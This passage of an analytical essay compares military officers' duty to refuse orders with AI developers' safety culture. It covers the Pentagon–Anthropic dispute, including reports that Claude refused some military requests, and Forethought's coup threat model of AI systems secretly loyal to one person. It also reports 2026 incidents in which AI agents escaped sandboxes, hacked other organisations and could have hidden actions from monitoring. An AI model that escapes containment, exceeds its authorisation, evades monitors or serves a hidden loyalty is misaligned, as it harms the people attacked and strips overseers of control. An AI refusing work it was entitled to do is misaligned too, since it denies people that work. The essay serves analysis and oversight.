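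American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath does not mention the president. Enlisted soldiers also promise to obey the president's orders, under regulations and military law. From 1934, German soldiers swore obedience to Hitler by name. An oath to a constitution gives an officer grounds for refusing a president, but it does not settle who decides what the constitution requires. If each officer decides for himself, the army has the freedom that MacArthur claimed after his dismissal. The oath is therefore most useful where courts can rule on the question and the president obeys them.

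An order can also be lawful but harmful. *The Soldier in the Illiberal State is a Professional Dead End* (Lee, 2025) contrasts officers with doctors, lawyers and clergy, whose professions oblige them to refuse unethical work even when a client asks for it. The dominant view among American officers is that they must carry out a lawful order even if it violates their professional ethics. Andrew Milburn, a Marine officer, disagreed in *Breaking Ranks* (2010), arguing that an officer must sometimes disobey a lawful order that would seriously harm the country, the military or his subordinates without a clearly greater benefit. This would make the officer a judge of policy, which the right to be wrong rules out.

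Without disobeying, an officer can argue in private, ask for the order in writing, request another post, retire quietly or resign in protest. Feaver called resignation in protest "a cure worse than the disease" in 2015, because it makes the military a political actor with its own preferences. Lee cites research suggesting that public resignations barely change public opinion, which would make them less dangerous than Feaver feared but also less useful.

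Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport surveyed Americans in June 2019 for *No Right to Be Wrong* and found that the public largely rejects the model. Respondents deferred heavily to the military's judgment about when to use force and were comfortable with senior officers joining public debates over policy. Their answers also depended on party. With Trump in office, Republicans deferred less to the military than Democrats, who wanted it to act as a check on him, even though conservatives might be expected to defer more. An officer who defies any president can therefore expect support from roughly half the country, so public opinion is a poor guide to whether the defiance was justified.

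### The United States in 2025 and 2026

These became practical questions after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. On 21 February 2025 he dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, less than halfway through Brown's four-year term. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy, and General James Slife, the Air Force's second-ranking officer. Hegseth also said he would replace the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. In April Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who ran the NSA.

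A president may remove senior officers without giving a reason, and Hooker counted this power among the foundations of civilian control. Truman dismissed MacArthur for a specific act of defiance, so other officers knew what to avoid. But when Trump removed Brown, he thanked him for his service and did not accuse him of any wrongdoing. Before taking office, Hegseth had called for Brown's removal and complained about the military's diversity programmes. Officers could reasonably conclude that their perceived politics affected whether they kept their posts, which would be a move towards what Huntington called subjective control.

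The removal of the lawyers bears more directly on unlawful orders, because commanders ask military lawyers whether an order is legal. Hegseth said he did not want the lawyers to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. A lawyer whose predecessor was removed has a reason to find an order lawful, though this does not show that the new lawyers give worse advice.

In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump took control of about 4,000 members of the California National Guard over the governor's objections and sent 700 Marines. In September a federal judge, Charles Breyer, ruled that the administration had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that restricts the use of the military to enforce civilian law. The government appealed. That month Trump told an assembly of generals and admirals that the military should use dangerous American cities as training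 grounds. Judges also blocked deployments to Portland and Chicago. On 23 December the Supreme Court refused to let the Chicago deployment go ahead because the government had not identified a law that allowed it. Eight days later Trump said he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

In these cases soldiers obeyed and judges decided whether the orders were lawful, as the usual doctrine recommends. The weakness of this process was that it was slow. Troops had been in Los Angeles for nearly three months by the time Breyer ruled.

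A court can't reverse the effects of some orders afterwards. From September 2025 American forces attacked boats in the Caribbean and killed people whom the administration accused of smuggling drugs. Many legal scholars called the strikes unlawful. The administration said the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and government lawyers supported that position. An officer who doubted that an order to strike a boat was lawful would have faced an official legal opinion that it was, and would have had no judge to ask for a ruling.

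On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence agencies, released a video telling service members that they could and must refuse illegal orders. They did not name any order. Trump called this seditious and said such behaviour was punishable by death. Hegseth said the video would create doubt among the troops. The lawmakers had stated the law correctly, though Hegseth's objection has some force, because a soldier who is told to refuse illegal orders, without an example, may refuse a lawful one and go to prison.

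In January 2026 Hegseth censured one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank and pension. In February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge, Richard Leon, blocked Kelly's punishment, ruling that it probably violated his freedom of speech. Hegseth said the government would appeal. The attempt to punish Kelly may still have discouraged other retired officers from speaking out, since few of them have a senator's resources or audience.

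### Whether officers should keep serving

Lee responded in December 2025 to Peter Mitchell, who had recently taught at West Point. Mitchell had asked what serving as an officer might look like in a "post-liberal" America and sketched five kinds of regime that might replace the present one. He thought the military would follow a new system and should do so. Lee replies that all five are authoritarian, and that officers would help build such a regime gradually by carrying out one order after another.

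Lee's main argument is that officers, unlike doctors, must carry out lawful orders that offend their ethics, so the moral standing of their work depends on the government that gives the orders. A government that voters cannot remove has no legitimate claim to that obedience, so there can be no legitimate profession of arms under it. Lee adds that officers owe obedience to civilians because the Constitution requires it, and that they cannot use this duty to justify helping to dismantle the Constitution. She thinks senior officers should ask themselves when staying in service does more harm than good.

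She thinks officers should disobey only unlawful orders, and she considers disobedience the most damaging form of resistance. But she thinks the norm against public resignation may need to change, because the Pentagon now discloses so little that an officer who resigns may be the only person to tell the public what is happening. She also advises officers to decide in advance which orders they would refuse, and to discuss this with people who will hold them to it. The survey of Liberian soldiers supports this advice, since their training in two norms had not prepared them for an order that brought the two into conflict.

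It is hard to say when a government has become illegitimate. Trump, for example, had won an election a year earlier, and voters were due to choose a new Congress a year later. An officer who resigns too early gives up her post over an ordinary policy dispute, while one who waits for certainty may by then have helped the government do harm. Resignation also lets the government choose her successor. If the most scrupulous officers leave first, the officer corps becomes more compliant, and those who remain may see that as a reason to stay.

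The administration's supporters deny that there is a crisis. Hegseth said after the first dismissals that they were not unprecedented and that a president deserves to choose his own commanders. On this view, civilian control became stronger in 2025, and scholars who had spent decades defending civilians' right to be wrong abandoned that principle when they disliked who won an election. *The Process Is Working* had made a milder version of the argument about Trump's first term. Supporters can also point out that courts heard the challenges to the deployments and that Trump withdrew the troops after losing in court.

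The 2019 survey gives some support to the charge of partisanship, because both parties' principles shifted depending on who was president. But partisanship does not explain the court rulings. A Republican president appointed Judge Leon, Trump appointed the judge who blocked the Portland deployment, and the Supreme Court has a conservative majority. There is good evidence that the administration exceeded its legal powers in particular cases. The truth of Lee's broader claim, that the country is sliding into authoritarian rule, depends on what happens at later elections.

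### A supplier that refused

The same question of who may refuse a lawful request arose between the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, and the AI developer Anthropic. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models for military purposes in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped all but two of the restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It would not allow Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to carry out lethal attacks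 without human involvement.

The government argued that elected leaders, not contractors, decide how the country fights, within the law. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, objected to a company "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" while benefiting from supplying the military. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so it was defending its right to decide. The Pentagon also worried about reliability, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether his software will do what he asks. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), which favours the government's side, reports that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents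 and intercepted messages that described violence.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own, and that AI could make surveillance of a whole population practical. It had told the department about its limits openly, and the department could buy from another supplier. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first penalties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its own defence contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If that is right, the department can apparently work with such limits, though much depends on how the limits are worded in each contract and who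 enforces them.

The right to be wrong does not fit this dispute well, because an officer accepts a duty to obey when she takes her commission, while a company has only the duties in its contract and in law. But a company whose software helps to run military operations has more influence over them than one that declines to sell boots. If the two sides could not agree, the department could have ended the contract. This would have preserved both principles, because officials would still have decided how to fight and the company would still have decided what to sell.

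The government went much further. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The government normally uses this label to exclude companies that might expose it to spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its other contractors to use it.

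Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the penalties that month and ruled against the government on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and found that officials had punished the company for its speech and denied it a hearing beforehand. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026), but she saw no sign that officials believed Anthropic would sabotage its model.

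The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law, which covers a wider range of risks. In April it declined to suspend the designation, giving weight to the fact that the country was at war. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that there was no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority reasoned that because the company builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that it would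 build in more. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" in the statute and that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

After that ruling, the department could remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the rest of the government could still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic said the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 18 November the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear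 the case, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Congress may settle the matter first. A spectator at a July hearing wrote in *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) that a pending defence bill would stop the department from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. As of November, a supplier that built limits into its software and disclosed them honestly could still lose the business of the department and its contractors.

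### Armies that could not refuse

Limits in software matter more if software takes over work that soldiers and officials do now. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that nobody has ever seized or kept power alone. A dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. Forethought argues that AI could remove this constraint, even in established democracies.

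Suppose a coup needs 200 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 1.8 per cent. If the plotter instead uses 200 copies of one AI system with the same 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses could be close to 98 per cent, because copies tend to react to the same order in the same way. Real soldiers watch one another and often follow the crowd, so 1.8 per cent is too low for them. But a plotter could test copies of the AI system in private beforehand, while rehearsing a coup with his colonels would risk exposure.

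Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. In the first, a leader openly arranges for AI systems to obey him. A head of state who is commander-in-chief can plausibly demand that military robots follow his orders, and wartime designers under pressure may not settle what the robots should do when those orders conflict with the law. In the second, the head of an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to himself. If AI systems already do most of the company's research, he can tell one generation to build the same loyalty into the next without any employee noticing, until an army buys systems that are secretly loyal to him. In the third, a few people have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack military equipment or design weapons. A plotter would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed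 out.

The proposed safeguards follow the same division. The first group consists of rules: AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should use systems from several developers. Developers would write some of these rules into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and others into their contracts with governments. The second group is meant to enforce the rules. Several independent teams would try to get a model to break them, and developers would keep and review records of how people use it. Auditors would examine the model's training data and inner workings for hidden loyalties, and security measures would apply even to senior executives. The third group would spread power by giving legislators, auditors and other organisations access to advanced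 systems and to information about them.

One objection to the argument is that it concerns AI systems that did not exist when Forethought published the report in April 2025. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and two of the three dangers also require armies or governments to rely heavily on that AI. Generals have good reasons to be cautious about weapons that might disobey them. Davidson and his co-authors accept that armies will be careful in normal times, but expect competition with a rival power to make them rush. They want the rules in place before AI can help with a coup, because a leader who already has the means to seize power will not agree to give them up.

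A leader might also remove the safeguards. Forethought concedes this but argues that some would be hard to remove, because a government cannot change the terms of its contract for an AI system without the supplier's agreement. In the Anthropic dispute, the government got round this by asking for new terms, punishing Anthropic when it refused and signing with a competitor. A safeguard that depends on one company's contract is weak unless other suppliers insist on the same terms or the legislature puts them into law.

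The safeguards may also take power from elected officials. An AI system that refuses orders it considers illegal is deciding a legal question, and its developer has shaped how it decides. This is a stronger form of the private veto that the government's supporters objected to. Forethought admits that it is unclear what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. Developers could copy military law and train systems to refuse only patently illegal orders. That would stop a robot from firing on a parliament, but not a leader from dismantling a democracy through steps that each look lawful, which is the situation Lee fears for human officers.

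Using several AI developers resembles counterbalancing with rival armed forces, for which the evidence is mixed. The forces De Bruin studied fought back mainly to protect their own positions. An AI system has no career to protect, so it would resist only if its developers had trained it to. Sharing advanced systems widely is also risky, because the same capabilities could help terrorists. Where public release is too dangerous, Forethought suggests that developers give access to many people within the company, its auditors and the branches of government.

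Human refusal has not been a dependable check either, as the Liberian soldiers of 1979 and the Turkish conscripts of 2016 showed. An AI system that reliably recognised an attack on a parliament and refused to join it might be a better check than frightened young soldiers. But the leaders most likely to order such an attack also have the most reason to buy a system that would obey them.

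## Internal safety culture at AI developers

An AI system will refuse to help with a coup only if its developer has trained it to refuse. Someone at the company has to decide that this training is worth the time and the lost sales, and developers make many such decisions before anyone outside has seen the model. The public therefore depends a good deal on developers' safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats danger when safety takes time or money.

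### How far the comparison with armies holds

Like an army, an AI developer has expertise that its overseers lack, and its products could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. It also keeps much of its work secret, partly for good reasons, since anyone who stole a model's weights (the numbers set during training) could run the model without its safeguards.

The differences between armies and AI developers mostly make developers harder to control. A general answers to a chain of command headed by someone voters can remove, while a developer's chief executive answers to directors and private owners, and its employees swear no oath to a constitution. An army does not lose its role by spending an extra month testing a weapon, but a developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that did not wait. In the compliance rule, this competition raises g, the gain from cutting a corner.

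AI engineers do not belong to a settled profession. They have the expertise that Huntington required of a profession, but their client is their employer, and they have no common schools or standards of admission. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, and no professional body can strike off an engineer who hides a dangerous test result. Written codes of ethics exist, but in the experiment that tested the ACM's code, reading it made no measurable difference to software developers' answers to ethical questions. Unlike a military officer, an engineer can resign and join a competitor, so a company that needs her has some reason to listen to her.

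Even a very safe developer may answer to nobody outside the company, just as a secret service may have scrupulous officers but a minister who never asks what they do. If the developer's executives slow development out of conscience, the public benefits, but it did not make that decision and cannot require the same one next time.

### Who can overrule each restraint

A developer that wants careful staff can try to hire people who already care about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many of its recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down why they did so, and says those employers then take more interest in the practice. This is part of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that careful work is possible and competition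 for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some applicants cite the practice only to fit in.

Hiring people for their commitment to a company's mission is nearly the opposite of what Janowitz wanted. He hoped that officers would share the values of the whole society, while such a company gathers people who already agree with one another and with its founders. Executives also decide whom to promote and dismiss, so employees who think a model is unsafe can rarely overrule them.

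A developer's nearest equivalent to military doctrine is its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that executives usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, for example, the leadership may accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards are in place. A company can also rewrite its framework, though at Anthropic the board has to approve the change.

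Executives also make public commitments, much as a commander sets an example. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a serious commitment, but he and his colleagues would judge whether the condition was met. They could also change their minds, and only the board could hold him to his word. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice the danger in time.

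Some developers also give safety staff a formal say over releases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The leadership can decide without it, but a board committee can review that decision and the board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision jointly with the chief executive. Google DeepMind once named the three councils that reviewed such matters, but the 2025 version of its framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function". xAI is vague about how it decides. Stelling and colleagues found few arrangements like the one the Columbia accident board wanted for NASA, in which those who assess the danger do not depend on those responsible for meeting the deadline.

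Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most unusual of these bodies. The company described the trust's powers in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elect and remove a majority of its directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can replace the directors who could.

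According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven founders also control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, through a company in which each has one vote. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote them, however many shares they buy. This protects the founders from investors who want faster releases, but also from those who want slower ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a strong check on outside investors but a weaker one on the people who run the company.

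Much also depends on who the trustees and directors are. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board's safety and risk committee had two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former official in Trump's White House. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance but not to AI safety. A trustee without technical knowledge would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell her what to worry about, as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

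The other large developers have no comparable trust. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose executives can overrule DeepMind's managers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI. An employee at Meta or xAI who thinks the man in charge is taking too big a risk has nobody inside the company to appeal to.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

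On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and it clearly had the legal power to remove him. Within days more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. He returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

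The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman is weak evidence about safety, because a law firm that reviewed the affair reported that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. It is better evidence about the power to punish. Truman could dismiss MacArthur because other officers accepted that he was entitled to, whereas OpenAI's employees rejected the board's decision and could work elsewhere. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a high price, so loyalty to Altman may not have been their only motive. OpenAI had recruited them for a mission that put humanity's interests ahead of profit, yet they overwhelmingly sided with Altman against the board meant to protect that mission.

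Several people who worked on safety left OpenAI in spring 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team. Journalists revealed that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped these terms. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking developers to let staff warn the public about risks.

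These departures show that some employees held their ethos strongly enough to give up money and position for it. They also suggest that this ethos did not govern the company's decisions, at least in the view of people well placed to know. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which fits Amodei's claim that careful people choose careful employers. But when careful people gather at one company, fewer remain at the others. Lee's scrupulous officers would create the same problem by resigning first.

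Employees who stay can sign an open letter, as some did with "Pacing the Frontier". They give up less by signing than they would by resigning, and executives can ignore the letter unless they fear that the signatories will leave. In 2023 OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to leave can be, although they used it to restore an executive rather than to delay a model.

### Promises that companies rewrote

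Anthropic described its first framework, published in 2023, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

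The argument is reasonable, and Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation with the silence of companies that had weakened their frameworks earlier. But a safety culture is supposed to withstand competitive pressure. A developer usually has a competitor close behind, so a promise to pause only if it has a comfortable lead may never take effect. The previous version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had released something equally dangerous without them.

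Other developers also measure their risk against their competitors'. Meta's framework applies its strictest rules only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a dangerous one already on sale might escape them. The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk to what competitors have already created. In a hypothetical example, two companies each allow themselves to release a model 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market. If they take turns, the riskiest model is almost twice as dangerous after seven releases, although neither company has broken its rule.

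Google DeepMind made its framework less precise in the same revision. The older version gave a doubling in the speed of AI research as an example of a dangerous capability, while the newer one mentions only a substantial acceleration. xAI went further. Its February 2025 draft committed it to outside tests of its safeguards, but the final version in August dropped this commitment and often used "may" where the draft had used "would". The draft also set limits on dangerous capabilities. In July, xAI released a model, Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded those limits, and the August version omitted the limits.

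Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may simplify its public document while tightening its internal practice, or may learn that an old limit made no sense. Unless the company explains the change, an outsider cannot tell whether it had such a reason or abandoned a rule that had become inconvenient. The timing of xAI's change makes it more plausible that xAI abandoned an inconvenient rule, but does not prove it.

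Since February Anthropic has relied more on public goals, which it calls a roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records which goals the company has met or changed. One goal was to build a method that finds ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. The company marked this complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The record makes it harder to move a deadline quietly, but Anthropic still decides whether it has met the goal. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans a policy on how fast AI research should go, rather than on which models are too dangerous to release.

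### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, mostly researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to compare these promises systematically. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: finding risks, analysing them, applying safeguards against them, and governance, which includes culture. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

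| Developer | Overall | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |

The median score across the twelve companies was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most could do much better without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent. This suggests that companies have not adopted board risk committees, internal auditors and similar arrangements that other industries already run. Anthropic's scores are based on its May 2025 policy, not the one that dropped the pledge to pause.

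The researchers looked for three kinds of commitment to a safety culture: statements from leaders that managing risk matters, attention to risk in employees' daily work, and protection for people who speak up. Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50 per cent for their leaders' statements, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent. On daily work, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75 per cent, because it promised regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger.

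Anthropic and G42 scored 90 per cent on speaking up. Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised not to impose any duty of silence that would stop employees raising safety concerns. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy but scored only 25 per cent, because it did not promise in its framework to protect people who used the policy. The rules OpenAI had imposed on departing staff show why such a promise matters.

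These figures measure what companies wrote down. xAI scored 75 per cent for protecting people who speak up but 5 per cent for its safeguards, and it released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised. A company with good habits would still score badly if its document was short, and careful drafting could earn a high score without good habits. AI Lab Watch, an index that also counted research and published tests, rated Google DeepMind at 20 per cent and Meta at 5, although Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on framework commitments alone. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

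A framework can still reveal something about culture, such as who has authority to stop a release and whether a company is willing to be held to a firm promise. It cannot show whether a junior engineer who reported a bad result would be thanked or moved to another team. The FAA's expert panel found a gap between written policy and practice at Boeing only after reading surveys and interviewing hundreds of people. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations come to treat the rituals of risk management as an end in themselves, and they recommend rewarding the critics whom most companies find tiresome. To learn whether a developer does this, someone would have to find out how it has treated such critics in the past.

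### Restraint before and after incidents

A developer with a strong ethos should sometimes hold back before anything has gone wrong and before outsiders demand it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. The first pauses either company disclosed came later that summer, after their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations' computers.

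After an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had also suspended outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and, briefly, testing by its own staff.

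In September OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its safeguards, but neither had verified this.

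These pauses delayed both companies' work, and no law is known to have forced either to stop. The evidence cannot show how far they acted from conscience rather than self-interest. An organisation with no professional ethos might have fixed the immediate fault and carried on. But any company whose systems have just broken into other people's computers has to repair the fault, and it also has reason to fear lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. A long repair is not proof of a safety culture, and nobody treats the two years FirstEnergy spent repairing Davis-Besse as such.

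OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI apparently acted before the model had harmed any member of the public. But the company was already under intense scrutiny after the summer's incidents, so the case cannot show what it would have done a year earlier.

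Anthropic's most recent delay has the strongest claim to be voluntary. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the decision. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior people from the teams that build its models. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Nine months earlier, the company had withdrawn its written pledge to pause, so it was being more cautious than its policy required.

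Outside pressure on Anthropic came before the delay, even if no incident did. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes how several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. Nobody outside the company knows how much this pressure influenced the decision.

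Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when trading opened that day, despite the delay. Rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with safety. If investors reward caution, Amodei's Race to the Top becomes more plausible, because an executive would not need much professional ethos to slow down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly, and investors might be less tolerant of a longer one.

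Anthropic's policy on using AI to build better AI shows more clearly how far it will go alone. Each model could help design a stronger successor faster than people can check the results. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model for this work, and said Anthropic would try waiting 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of even the shorter period. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had told investors the month before that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this kind of self-improvement. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep its own wait short until its competitors must wait too. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

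## Outside checks on AI developers

The incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training in 2026 also tested how quickly outsiders learn that a developer has lost control of a model. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little human help, got into other organisations' computer systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

### Who noticed the breaches

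| Case | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When others learned | Sanction by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Public: 16 July. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July | None yet; California has sued, and the EU has asked for information |
| OpenAI agents at Australian government sites, including a Medicare portal | June | OpenAI or outside reviewers, after the July attack | Public: by mid-October. OpenAI says it has told the organisations affected | None yet; the California suit covers such cases |
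| Four Anthropic cases | Some from April | Anthropic | Public: 30 July for three, September for the fourth | None yet; the EU has asked for information |
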